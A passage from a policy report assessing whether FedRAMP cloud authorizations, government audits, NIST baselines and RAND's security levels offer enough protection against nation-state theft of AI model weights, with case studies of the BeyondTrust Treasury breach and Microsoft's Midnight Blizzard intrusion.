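Duflo and colleagues believe that all third-party audit markets have this conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. FedRAMP assessments are probably biased in the same direction, though I expect the bias to be a good deal smaller.

Plants in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably took no measurements. The regulator barely read the reports. FedRAMP assessors, however, must submit scan files and test evidence, and FedRAMP's reviewers have sent poor work back.

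Reputation may also do more to keep FedRAMP assessors honest. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, but add that recent American history suggests these incentives aren't enough without oversight.

Leniency is also harder to detect in security assessments than in pollution audits. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the first. A second assessor could repeat a vulnerability scan in the same way, but no instrument measures whether a capable attacker would get in. An assessor can run an easy penetration test without inventing any data, and the report may look much like one from a hard test that found nothing.

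In a FedRAMP assessment, the nearest equivalent to a reading just below the limit is a risk rated Moderate, one level below High. Someone with several of an assessment firm's Rev5 reports could count how often the firm lowered risks from High to Moderate and read its reasons. A high count might only mean that the clients had good compensating safeguards, but a firm that nearly always accepts its clients' arguments for a lower rating deserves less trust.

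FedRAMP could use back-checks without changing who pays assessors. Each year, it could pick a small random sample of assessments, have a second firm repeat some of the tests, and publish how often the results differed. Until someone does this, nobody outside the program can reliably measure how lenient assessors are.

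## What have GAO and inspectors general found?

Government auditors could recheck assessors' work to show how lenient assessors are. GAO and the inspectors general at most large agencies, who work inside their agencies but independently of management, have published audits of federal cloud security for more than a decade. These audits have mostly tested how agencies use cloud services, with much less testing of providers' security and hardly any of assessors' work.

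If an agency never reads a provider's package, the agency has failed at its own job, but the provider may still be secure. A finding that an assessor overlooked serious flaws gives more reason to doubt the security of every service that the firm has passed.

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) is the largest audit of FedRAMP, and GAO followed it with narrower audits in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) examined military systems in *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023). GSA OIG examined the FedRAMP office in *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019).

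| Audit | Sample | Method | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA OIG, March 2019 | The FedRAMP office | Review of its mission, goals and objectives | The office's management |
| GAO, December 2019 | 10 systems at four agencies; 24 agencies and 47 providers surveyed | Reading documents; surveys and interviews | Agencies' use of cloud services, and opinions of FedRAMP |
| DoD OIG, February 2023 | Five military systems on three authorized services | Interviews; reading authorization and monitoring documents | Agencies' use, and indirectly the providers' security |
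| GAO, May 2023 | Cloud systems at four agencies | Rating six security practices | Agencies' use |
| GAO, January 2024 | Six agencies and 13 providers | Questionnaires and interviews | Costs and complaints |
| GAO, June 2026 | Eight systems at four agencies | Reading documents; interviews | Agencies' use |

### Missing test results in 2019

For its 2019 audit, GAO picked 10 agency systems that ran on widely used authorized services. They belonged to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), GSA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Agency for International Development. GAO chose 24 of the 97 core controls, the ones that needed retesting at least once a year, and checked whether the agencies' documents covered them.

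All 10 systems had a security assessment report, but only three of the reports summarized the results for all the selected controls. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems.

GAO counted only the controls that the agencies were responsible for, which are the ones they add to the provider's service or share with the provider, so its findings don't show that FedRAMP assessors skipped many of their tests. A missing summary could also mean that an agency did the test but failed to write it up. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which is part of HHS, complained that GAO had focused narrowly on paperwork.

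EPA objected that an accredited assessor had fully documented the test results for its system. GAO replied that none of the documents summarized how EPA had tested its fix for a critical control that had previously failed. This gap is more serious than an incomplete form because the documents did not show whether the fix had worked.

GAO found similar gaps in the other paperwork:

- **Security plans:** nine of the 10 did not fully describe the agency's controls.
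- **Lists of open weaknesses:** nine systems had open weaknesses, and all nine lists lacked some required information, such as who would fix a problem or what the fix would cost.
- **Approval letters:** FedRAMP had received a letter approving the cloud service for only three of the 10 systems. Without the letters, it might not know which agencies to warn when it revokes an authorization or a provider has a security incident.

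An AI company that keeps its weights on an authorized cloud is in much the same position as these agencies, because it also has to carry out its own share of the controls. GAO's sample was too small to represent all agencies, but it suggests that even customers legally required to do their share often can't show that they did. An AI company has a stronger commercial motive to protect its weights, but it usually has no outside auditor checking its share.

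### What agencies and providers think of assessors

GAO's 2019 report also included a 2018 survey of the 24 largest agencies. Of the 23 that answered a question about third-party assessments, 10 found them very beneficial, 11 moderately beneficial and one slightly beneficial. The remaining respondent had no experience with them.

This is encouraging, but agencies had reasons to like the assessments even if they weren't thorough. Officials told GAO that assessors' work made their own reviews easier and avoided duplication. A lenient assessment saves an agency as much time as a strict one, and possibly more because it leaves fewer problems to discuss.

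GAO also asked agencies whether FedRAMP had made their data more secure. Eleven said it had, 10 said security had stayed the same, and two did not answer. One said its data had become less secure because moving to the cloud had reduced its control over the data and its insight into how the provider protected it, for example through encryption.

OMB objected that the survey measured perceptions rather than whether FedRAMP was meeting its objectives. GAO answered that it had wanted participants' views. The answers are still limited evidence about theft by a foreign government, because an agency that didn't know its data had been stolen might sincerely report that they were safe. The agencies were also comparing authorized clouds with their own earlier arrangements, and a service could be a clear improvement on an old government data center but still be vulnerable to a state hacking team.

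Officials were less positive in interviews. They said the quality of authorization packages varied and inconsistencies had forced some agencies to do extra work. They thought the Joint Authorization Board, a panel of three chief information officers that granted some authorizations at the time, did more detailed reviews than agencies did. Most authorizations came through agencies and so may have been based on less thorough reviews.

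Some agencies also reported that providers had been unable to comply with federal requirements for encryption and multifactor authentication. FedRAMP's director replied that the Moderate and High baselines include both, but this does not show whether providers were complying.

GAO asked providers about assessors again for its January 2024 report. It sent questionnaires to 13 providers, and 11 responded. GAO identified engaging with assessors as one of six main challenges and gave a lack of consistency as an example.

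Providers have a stake in how they are assessed, and some may have complained because their assessor was strict. But if two accredited firms can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, an authorization depends partly on which firm the provider hired. Questionnaires can't show how often this happens, so the complaints are a reason to ask who did the assessment, but they don't prove that assessments are poor.

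In the same report, one provider put its assessor costs alone at about $367,000, which gives some idea of how much money assessors have at stake.

The 2024 report also contains some of the better evidence that FedRAMP improves security. Providers told GAO that they had to update their infrastructure to meet federal requirements, and three included that expense in their estimates of authorization costs. This suggests that the process makes some providers change their systems as well as describe them, though GAO did not report whether the updates would have hindered a capable attacker.

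### Five officials who did not read the package

DoD OIG came closest to examining providers' security. Its auditors picked five Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps systems that ran on three commercial cloud services. All three cloud services had a FedRAMP authorization and a separate DoD authorization, which can require up to 47 additional controls.

Before approving a system, the responsible official must consider the risks in the cloud service underneath it. This means reading the assessor's reports, the list of open weaknesses and the monthly monitoring reports, and continuing to review such documents afterwards. None of the five officials could show that they had done all of this:

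- **Army:** the official didn't know about the requirement and believed that the FedRAMP and Defense Department processes had already dealt with those risks.
- **Navy:** the official relied on the two authorizations and on scans of the Navy's own system, which would not reveal the provider's weaknesses.
- **Air Force, first system:** the official reported reading about the risks before the first approval but had no evidence of it, and did not review the later monitoring documents.
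- **Air Force, second system:** after approving the system, the official relied on internal scans.
- **Marine Corps:** the official never asked for the documents.

DoD OIG concluded that all five officials had believed the authorization processes were enough to reduce the risk to their systems. They therefore let an authorization replace the security judgment they were supposed to make themselves under FedRAMP's rules.

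DoD OIG's auditors read the documents and found vulnerabilities in the authorized services that could let attackers get around login checks, gain higher privileges or change system settings. An attacker trying to steal model weights would want all of these abilities. DoD OIG recommended that providers fix all such vulnerabilities or document why the risk was low. The public version of the report withholds the number of vulnerabilities, so outsiders can't judge whether the services were maintained worse than usual.

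The finding reflects badly on the officials but is more mixed for FedRAMP. The auditors worked from the records of assessments and monitoring, so the process had already detected and documented these flaws, and the officials it was meant to inform hadn't used the information. But the flaws were in services that had passed both FedRAMP's process and a stricter one.

Five systems are a small sample, but finding the same problem in all five is informative. If half of all such officials had read the documents, there would be only about a 3% chance that five chosen at random had all failed to read them. The auditors did not choose the systems at random, and two belonged to the Air Force, so the real probability is harder to estimate. DoD OIG said only that the problem could be systemic across the department.

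The Army agreed to have its official review the approval. The Navy planned to improve how officials for the Navy and Marine Corps systems obtained and reviewed the documents. The Air Force promised better guidance but didn't say whether its officials would reevaluate their two systems, and DoD OIG lists one recommendation as still open, the one asking for that reevaluation. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which grants the department's own cloud authorizations, agreed to keep working with FedRAMP to get providers to fix vulnerabilities or document that they accept the risk.

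AI companies may cite the number of agencies that use their products as a sign of security. DoD OIG's audit suggests that this number deserves little weight unless the agencies can show that they examined the authorization package.

### Whether agencies monitor services afterwards

In 2019, the documents for monitoring a provider were copy-protected PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets, which agencies could not readily feed into their own security software. Staff had to open each file, find the relevant control and confirm that they had the latest version. Twenty-one of 23 agencies told GAO that continuous monitoring needed improvement. Some didn't know that FedRAMP's document portal could notify them when a provider uploaded something new.

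GAO recommended that FedRAMP allow more automation and that GSA clarify its guidance on responsibilities. More than four years later, in January 2024, GAO reported that GSA had clarified the guidance but had not fully carried out the recommendation on automation. The 20x path is partly an attempt to solve this problem, since it requires providers to produce security data that software can read.

GAO's May 2023 audit covered the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. None had fully implemented all six practices GAO examined, which included monitoring and planning for incidents. Some had written a monitoring plan but not fully carried it out. GAO made 35 recommendations and says nine were still not fully implemented in April 2026.

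For the June 2026 audit, GAO examined one software service and one platform service at each of four agencies: the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA), and the Small Business Administration (SBA). It judged that the agencies had fully performed continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems. For that rating, an agency had to have a working plan, review the provider's reports, use tools to manage vulnerabilities, and collect and review audit logs, which record who did what on a system.

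The agencies did better on reviewing providers' monitoring reports, which is the part that most directly concerns FedRAMP. They showed that they had done this for six of the eight systems, but GAO found no such evidence for one State system and one SBA system. The agencies showed that they had collected and reviewed audit logs for five systems. VA's own policy requires it to collect logs from all its cloud systems, but it could not show that it had done so for either of the two that GAO examined.

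The logs may matter more than the reports for detecting a stealthy theft. A log might show an administrator's account copying an unusual amount of data at three in the morning, but it is unlikely to reveal the theft if nobody reads it.

Some of the low marks may reflect poor record-keeping rather than poor monitoring, because GAO gave credit only for what an agency could prove. A draft of the report included a finding against Transportation, but GAO withdrew it after the department produced documents it had not previously supplied. Transportation received full marks for both its systems. State said the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization. SBA promised a signed security plan but never delivered it.

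The 2019, 2023 and 2026 results don't show whether monitoring has improved. GAO used different criteria each time, and it excluded the eight agencies in the two earlier audits from the 2026 one. The 2026 audit also excluded infrastructure services, the type of cloud service where an AI company would most likely store and run its weights.

### The wider pattern in 35 audits

*Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security*, which the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency released in March 2026, draws on 35 audits that GAO and 19 inspectors general issued between 2014 and 2024, and groups their findings into six themes. An audit could count toward more than one theme.

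| Theme | Audits with findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and monitoring data | 15 | The Federal Housing Finance Agency did not encrypt stored data on a cloud system (2023) |
| Assessing and authorizing systems | 13 | Assessment reports at the Securities and Exchange Commission left out vulnerability information (2019) |
| Overseeing providers | 12 | None of the Interior Department contracts that auditors reviewed set penalties for missing service levels (2024) |
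| Managing identity and access | 12 | At the Postal Service, 82% of accounts had gone unused for 90 days but still had access (2015) |
| Managing configuration | 11 | The Transportation Department lacked baseline security settings (2023) |
| Continuous monitoring | 10 | The Internal Revenue Service skipped required FedRAMP security reviews for one platform (2022) |

These counts are not failure rates, because the working group kept only the 35 of 42 audits that had findings in common and did not test whether agencies had since fixed the problems. But the same basic failures occur across many agencies over a decade. They are mostly failures by customers, and the working group addressed all its recommendations to agencies rather than to providers or assessors.

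The Interior Department's February 2024 audit concerned the risk of unauthorized access to cloud data. Auditors found that the department had no complete inventory of its cloud systems and had not ensured that it bought them from FedRAMP-approved providers. Its chief information officer therefore didn't know everything that needed protection. An AI company could have the same problem with its model weights if researchers make copies that the security team doesn't know about.

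*Best Practices* also describes how the Commerce Department's inspector general examined the Census Bureau's cloud systems in 2019, before the 2020 census. Administrators had not fully implemented the security baselines, which are standard protective settings. The Bureau's security assessments should have caught this, but some never took place, and others wrongly recorded the baselines as in place.

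The same auditors found that the Bureau had not protected the keys to its most powerful cloud accounts with multifactor authentication, so anyone who stole the keys could have used them like a username and password. The auditors later learned that the cloud service did not support multifactor authentication for these accounts, to discourage customers from using the accounts. They concluded that the Bureau should have disabled them.

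The Census failures were in the customer's part of the system, so they don't show that a FedRAMP assessor made a mistake. They do show that a wrong assessment can be worse than none. Without an assessment, a careful manager knows that a safeguard still needs checking, but a false record that it is in place gives the manager a reason to check something else.

In another 2019 audit, HHS's inspector general tested the security of a cloud system that holds personal and medical information about participants in a National Institutes of Health (NIH) research program. The auditors found vulnerabilities that could have exposed this information. They also found that NIH had not adequately monitored whether the provider's controls were good enough. *Best Practices* does not mention whether the system had a FedRAMP authorization, but the case is an example of what auditors can find when they test a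 system instead of only reading about it.

### An audit of FedRAMP that changed subject

GSA's inspector general had planned to review FedRAMP's "authorization and accreditation process for third party providers". That review might have covered how the program approves assessors. During the early work, the inspector general concluded there were risks in the FedRAMP office itself and examined the office's goals and objectives instead.

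GSA's inspector general found that the FedRAMP office lacked an adequate structure of mission, goals and objectives. As a result, the office could not adequately measure its own effectiveness, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP office lacks mission clarity, watchdog says*. The inspector general recommended a single concise mission statement and more specific, measurable objectives, MeriTalk reported. It revisited the office's plan for correcting these problems in *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2023).

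In 2019, FedRAMP had existed for more than seven years and still had no good way to tell how well it was working, although its vague mission statement didn't in itself make cloud services easier to break into. The program had plenty of data on its growth. GAO reported that agencies' use of its authorizations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, but those figures don't measure the quality of the assessments.

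### Assessors' work remains mostly unchecked

None of the GAO or Defense Department audits described here repeated an assessor's tests on a provider's systems. GAO mainly read agencies' documents and asked people for their views, and DoD OIG relied on existing reports about the providers. Auditors who work this way can discover that a provider left a reported flaw open, but they will usually miss a flaw that the assessor never found or an easy penetration test that the assessor reported as a hard one.

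The absence of assessor scandals in these audits is therefore only weakly reassuring. Problems with the pollution audits in Gujarat went unnoticed until somebody repeated the measurements.

The evidence that GAO and DoD OIG did collect suggests that assessments are useful but uneven. Agencies that had experience with them thought they helped, and DoD OIG found serious vulnerabilities just by reading the documents the authorization process had generated. But some officials found that packages varied in quality, and some providers found assessors inconsistent. Both complaints are about differences between assessments, so the quality of the particular assessment behind an AI company's authorization matters more to an outsider than the average quality.

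## Were the required controls chosen to stop a nation-state attacker?

Even a flawless assessment shows only that a provider meets the requirements the assessor tested. FedRAMP took most of its Rev5 requirements from NIST's baselines, which NIST selected according to how much harm a breach would do, not who might cause it. NIST warns that these baselines do not address advanced persistent threats, its term for attackers with the skill and patience of an intelligence service. FedRAMP has added some controls that would help against these attackers, but its High baseline leaves out several of the protections that would make model weights hardest to steal.

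### From harm to a list of controls

An agency separately rates the possible harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the federal standards FIPS 199 and FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system and determines its baseline. NIST calls this the high water mark in SP 800-53B, which sets the baselines.

A system for dispatching ambulances could therefore rate High because an outage would kill people, even if nobody wanted to steal its data. It would start from the same controls as a database of secret informants. NIST reasons that a failure in one area usually affects the others, so it doesn't sort controls by the kind of harm they prevent. This is sensible for general protection, but a High rating doesn't show that anyone was particularly worried about theft.

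Under FIPS 199, harm to the nation counts as well as harm to the organization, so an official could easily rate the weights of a very capable model High. But NIST intends each baseline only as a starting point, which organizations should adjust to their own situation, considering factors such as "specific and credible threat information." FedRAMP sets one minimum list of controls for every provider at a given level, whether the service stores construction schedules or runs a frontier AI model. If a provider is an unusually attractive target for foreign spies, the provider or one of its agency customers has to decide to add controls.

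### The attackers NIST left out

SP 800-53B states the assumptions behind the baselines. Some are mundane, such as that information stays useful for days or weeks and that several people use each system. NIST then lists five conditions that the baselines do not address:

- Insider threats exist within the organization.
- Advanced persistent threats exist within the organization.
- The system handles classified information.
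- Laws or policies require specialized protection for the information.
- The system communicates with others across different security domains.

NIST warns that if any of these apply, more controls "are likely needed to ensure adequate protection". The first two plausibly apply to any company whose weights a government wants. NIST published nearly the same list in Revision 4 of SP 800-53, which contained the baselines until they moved to a separate publication in 2020, so the omission is long-standing and deliberate.

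NIST is less clear about what it means by threats that exist "within" an organization. It may mean attackers who are already inside the network, in which case the baselines could still be meant to keep attackers from getting in. It may also just mean attackers the organization has to deal with, whether or not they have got in. The difference matters little for weight theft, because a company that expects a foreign government to spend years trying to break in has to plan for it succeeding.

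Despite the list, the baselines may still help against spies and insiders. Even FedRAMP's Class B requires training on insider threats, and NIST says in a footnote that the baselines consider the nature of threats "to the extent feasible". NIST appears to expect the baselines to help without vouching that they are sufficient. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, evidently did not expect defenses alone to stop the most capable adversaries of the United States. NIST opens SP 800-53B with the board's 2017 warning that the country would have to rely heavily on deterrence against them for at least a decade.

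### What NIST adds for a persistent attacker

NIST does assume such an attacker in a separate publication, SP 800-172. It applies when contractors and other outside organizations hold sensitive but unclassified government information related to a critical program or a high value asset. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the 2021 edition in May. The details below come from the final public draft, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (NIST, 2025), and the published version may differ in places.

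The draft defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with the expertise and resources to combine cyber, physical and deceptive methods. It tries repeatedly over a long period, avoids detection and adapts to the defenders. Its typical aims include establishing a foothold in a system to take information out. This definition fits a government trying to steal model weights well.

NIST assumes that this attacker may get through even the best defenses, and its strategy has three parts:

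1. **Penetration-resistant architecture** gives the attacker fewer ways to get in and stay in.
2. **Damage-limiting operations** help the organization detect a successful intrusion and limit its effects, including the effects of intrusions it never detects.
3. **Cyber resiliency** keeps the organization working during an attack and helps it recover.

Some of the measures are quite different from ordinary compliance work. Organizations can periodically rebuild systems from a known good state, which may remove an undetected intruder, and keep long-term storage in isolated areas. They can also deceive attackers about the value and authenticity of what they are stealing. For example, an AI company could plant convincing files of worthless weights and watch for anyone who copies them.

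The draft's approach to scope would also suit model weights. It suggests that agencies can limit the extra requirements to components that handle the critical information, and to those that protect such components or offer a direct attack path to them. An AI company that applied this rule to its weights would have to include the research machines that load them, which a FedRAMP assessment can leave out.

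The table compares seven of the draft's requirements with FedRAMP's High baseline.

| Requirement in the SP 800-172 draft | How it hinders a persistent attacker | In FedRAMP High? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorization | Two people must approve a sensitive action, so one stolen account isn't enough | No |
| Decoys | Fake systems attract intruders and expose them | No |
| Threat hunting | Staff search for intruders that other defenses missed | No |
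| Citizenship requirements | Fewer people with access are exposed to pressure from a foreign government | No |
| Monitoring accounts for atypical use | Logins at odd hours or from odd places raise an alarm | Yes |
| Limits on simultaneous sessions | An intruder may be unable to use an account while its owner is logged in | Yes |
| Penetration testing | Testers find some of the ways in first | Yes |

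SP 800-172 supplements SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that NIST derived from the Moderate baseline. Because High is stricter than Moderate, it already includes some of the requirements that SP 800-172 adds.

The draft has 16 active requirements on access control, each based on a control in NIST's main catalog. Judging by the controls in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, the High baseline, now called Class D, includes five of those 16 controls. Several of the missing 11 concern metadata, data types and filters, and seem designed mainly for moving files between networks with different security levels. Dual authorization is the most important missing control for protecting model weights, because it can stop an attacker who has taken over a legitimate account. NIST recommends it against both that threat and dishonest employees.

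SP 800-172 is also optional until an agency puts it in a contract, and NIST does not expect agencies to select every requirement. The Pentagon chose some requirements from an earlier version of SP 800-172 for the top level of CMMC, its program for checking contractors' security, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*. A FedRAMP High authorization does not show that a provider meets SP 800-172.

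### FedRAMP's own additions

FedRAMP didn't simply copy NIST's baselines. Three of the controls it added are directly relevant to stolen files:

- **SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration:** the provider must try to stop information from leaving without permission, and must test whether it can. ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists this control in the Rev5 High baseline.
- **SI-4(18), detecting covert exfiltration:** the provider must monitor outbound traffic at points inside its network for hidden transfers. Schellman notes that Rev5 extended this to Moderate.
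- **CA-8(2), red-team exercises:** FedRAMP requires these at both Moderate and High.

High also includes AC-4(4), which requires the provider to stop encrypted information from bypassing its checks on data flows. This helps because a careful thief would encrypt the weights before sending them out.

These controls are the best reason to think that High offers some protection against weight theft in particular. But a provider can satisfy SC-7(10) with tools that look for customer records or credit card numbers in outgoing traffic. The control doesn't require the provider to test whether someone could move several hundred gigabytes of weights out over a few months, and no rule caps the total amount of data that can leave.

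FedRAMP also could have required more in places. Control CA-2(2), for example, requires specialized assessments, and NIST's options include insider threat assessments, malicious user testing and data leakage assessments. For this control, the older High baseline, FedRAMP's *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Catalog Revision 5*, required only an announced vulnerability scan, and other controls already required providers to scan for vulnerabilities.

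The older baseline was stricter than the current one in some respects. It gave a provider one hour to disable an employee's account after discovering that the employee posed a significant risk. FedRAMP now lets the provider choose the time limit and decide which risks count as significant. But the older baseline required monitoring for atypical use only on privileged accounts, such as those of administrators. Researchers can often load a model's weights without being administrators, so a provider could meet that requirement without monitoring their accounts.

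The 20x path doesn't start from a particular attacker either. One of its seven indicators for Class A requires providers to keep reviewing whether their systems are configured "to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". In October 2026 FedRAMP linked this indicator to the two exfiltration controls, but it still doesn't specify how much traffic to allow.

Under the June rules, a 20x Class D provider will need at least four automated methods of checking each indicator and 18 months of historical results. FedRAMP requires two methods and six months for Class C. Class D therefore requires more evidence, but these rules don't set more ambitious security goals for it.

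### RAND's scale of attackers

The best-known attempt to choose security measures by starting from the attacker is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and sorted possible attackers into five classes by the resources they could put into one operation. Each of their five security levels describes a system that would probably stop the corresponding class of attacker.

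| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organizations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
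| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The distinction between SL4 and SL5 is useful because "nation-state attacker" covers both. Many governments can mount SL4 operations, and they run them against many targets. Only a handful can mount an SL5 operation, and they would reserve it for a few very valuable targets, which might well include the weights of the most capable AI models.

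RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. It also recommends programs to detect malicious insiders and red teams that realistically imitate the relevant attackers. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running, would reduce what an intruder on the server can read.

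Stopping the strongest attackers requires measures that few ordinary businesses would tolerate. These include physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, purpose-built hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for research and training. RAND expected that defending against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

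Later projects have begun to turn these ideas into controls. The SL5 Task Force has worked on a standard for RAND's highest security level. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. Overlays adapt the general catalog of controls to a particular technology or group of users, so they are the natural way to fill the gap that NIST acknowledges in its baselines. Neither the task force's standard nor the overlays are part of FedRAMP's Rev5 High baseline.

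### Twelve protections for model weights

The table compares FedRAMP High with twelve protections that would help prevent weight theft. The ratings are judgments about the least a provider could do and still comply, for systems within the assessment's scope, though many providers do more.

| Protection | FedRAMP High | What the provider must do, and what it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Required | Encrypt the stored information it has identified as needing protection |
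| Multifactor login | Required | Use it for both ordinary and privileged accounts |
| Limits on outbound data | Partly | Try to prevent exfiltration and test for it, but without a cap on volume |
| Few people with access | Partly | Limit access to what each job needs, but the company defines the jobs |
| Alerts on unusual account use | Partly | Monitor accounts, but the provider defines what is unusual |
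| Vetting of insiders | Partly | Screen staff and train them about insider threats, but without checking for foreign pressure |
| Supply-chain checks | Partly | Assess and monitor suppliers, but without independently inspecting all their code or hardware |
| Adversary-style testing | Partly | Run a red-team exercise every year, but with no minimum for skill, time or secrecy |
| Few copies of the weights | Not required | Keep an inventory of systems, but with no limit on the number of copies |
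| Two-person approval for copying weights | Not required | Nothing |
| Hardware-protected computation | Not required | Separate running programs from one another, but weights can sit unencrypted in memory |
| Physical isolation | Not required | Separate data flows, but software separation is enough |

Which protections are missing matters more than how many. Encryption and multifactor login mainly make it harder for attackers to get in, while the four missing protections mostly limit what attackers can take once they are in or control an employee's account. An ordinary business has less need for those four because its staff have to copy and share files all day. Model weights are unusual because very few people ever need to take a full copy out of the building.

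Some of the gaps are also unavoidable in a program for cloud services, because a service that agencies reach over a network can't be completely isolated. RAND proposed isolated networks for training and research, which a company could run separately from its government product. It would be unfair to criticize FedRAMP for not requiring those networks, but a customer shouldn't assume that an authorized provider has them.

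### Why ordinary controls still matter

FedRAMP High's requirements for multifactor login, fast patching and limited access stop some attacks by governments as well as by criminals. State hackers often use stolen passwords and known software flaws, because these are cheap and don't reveal their best tools. An undisclosed flaw in widely used software may be worth millions of dollars, and it loses much of its value once a victim discovers it.

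NIST's design supports this view. Organizations are supposed to meet the basic requirements in SP 800-171 before adding the enhanced ones, such as decoys and threat hunting, because these do little for a company that leaves old accounts active. A company that fails the basic controls is almost certainly vulnerable to a foreign government.

The basic controls help less when the attacker can try many times. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of a government's attempts rely on phishing or known flaws, and that good ordinary controls stop three quarters of those but none of the others. The controls would then stop 60% of all attempts. But if the government made five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be 92%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an attacker who learned that phishing doesn't work would switch to something else, so the chance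 could be higher.

Ordinary controls therefore help more against SL4 attackers, who may move on to an easier target, than against SL5 ones.

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a system would probably stop, so matching FedRAMP's list of controls to a level takes judgment. If a provider implements the High baseline well, the systems in scope can reasonably be placed somewhere between SL2 and SL3. The baseline covers most of what a lone professional hacker would try. However, SL3 also covers malicious insiders, and a provider can comply with High while letting hundreds of employees load the weights without a second person's approval. Someone who gave more weight to the red-team exercise and the exfiltration tests could argue for a full SL3. SL4 is much harder to argue for, because High doesn't require the protections that would contain a capable state after it gets in. A provider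 with a High authorization may still have reached SL4, but only by adding measures that FedRAMP doesn't require.

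## How have authorized services and federal systems fared against real and simulated attackers?

FedRAMP High's required controls suggest that it would struggle to contain a capable state, and real attacks partly test that judgment. Between January 2024 and February 2025, three companies with FedRAMP authorizations learned of intrusions by state or suspected state hackers. As far as the public evidence shows, the attackers each time got in through systems the authorization didn't cover.

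| Company | Authorization at the time | Where the attackers got in | Would a required control have stopped them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | High for Azure Government | An old test account on the corporate side | Probably, since multifactor login blocks most password guessing |
| BeyondTrust | Moderate for its remote access products | A company account, on the way to the commercial edition | Not at the first step, but tighter control of keys might have contained them |
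| Commvault | High for its government edition | Its Azure environment, apparently the commercial one | Unclear, though narrower permissions might have limited the damage |

### The Treasury breach through BeyondTrust

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff operate a user's computer remotely. In April 2024, BeyondTrust (2024) announced a Moderate authorization for its Secure Remote Access products, which include Remote Support. That December, hackers used the cloud version of Remote Support to get into the Treasury Department.

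The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports that, according to BeyondTrust's investigation, hackers used an undisclosed flaw in another firm's application to reach a system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. There they obtained a key to a separate Amazon account that ran Remote Support for customers. The key allowed them to reset passwords, and they gained access to 17 customers' Remote Support services.

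The Treasury Department (2024) told Congress in a letter that the intruders had remotely accessed employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. It attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. CISA saw no sign that the hackers had reached any other federal agency.

A BeyondTrust spokesperson said the hacked service was a commercial one, distinct from the similar-sounding tool on the FedRAMP Marketplace, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers request briefing from Treasury secretary on Chinese hack* (2025). GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) likewise reported that the company's FedRAMP systems were unaffected. Some commentators, however, treated the breach as a failure of FedRAMP. *Looking Beyond FedRAMP* (2025), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, pointed to BeyondTrust's authorization and concluded that government standards don't guarantee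 safety.

CyberArk's *The US Treasury Attack* (2025) claims instead that the first logged events were on FedRAMP systems, but it gives no evidence. CyberArk competes with BeyondTrust, and both companies have an interest in the answer. BeyondTrust's version seems more likely because it specifies which product the hackers used.

No control reliably stops an attacker who knows of an undisclosed flaw. The second step was easier to prevent, because breaking into a different account shouldn't give an attacker a key to the service customers use. The controls on least privilege and credential management both address this. An assessor looking at that account might have noticed the problem, but one hired to examine only the government edition might never have looked there.

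BeyondTrust also found two undisclosed flaws in its own software during the investigation. According to CyberArk, the worse one scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and let outsiders run commands on Remote Support servers without logging in. If the government edition shared the affected code, an assessor had passed it earlier that year with this flaw in it. Patient state teams look for this kind of weakness. Missing it wouldn't prove the assessor was careless, since nobody else had publicly reported it.

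The company's monitoring detected unusual behavior on December 2, and Treasury learned of it on December 8. That is fairly quick for such cases, but it would be too slow to prevent the theft of model weights, which an attacker with a fast connection and no limit on outgoing data could copy in hours.

### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

In January 2024 Microsoft discovered that Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading its corporate email. By then Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US agencies, had held a High authorization for nearly four years, according to FedRAMP's *Azure Government (includes Dynamics 365)*.

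Microsoft (2024) traced the break-in to an old test account without multifactor authentication. The hackers guessed its password by trying a few likely ones on a small number of accounts. They made these attempts through home internet connections, which made them look like ordinary users. They then took over an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment and used it to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes.

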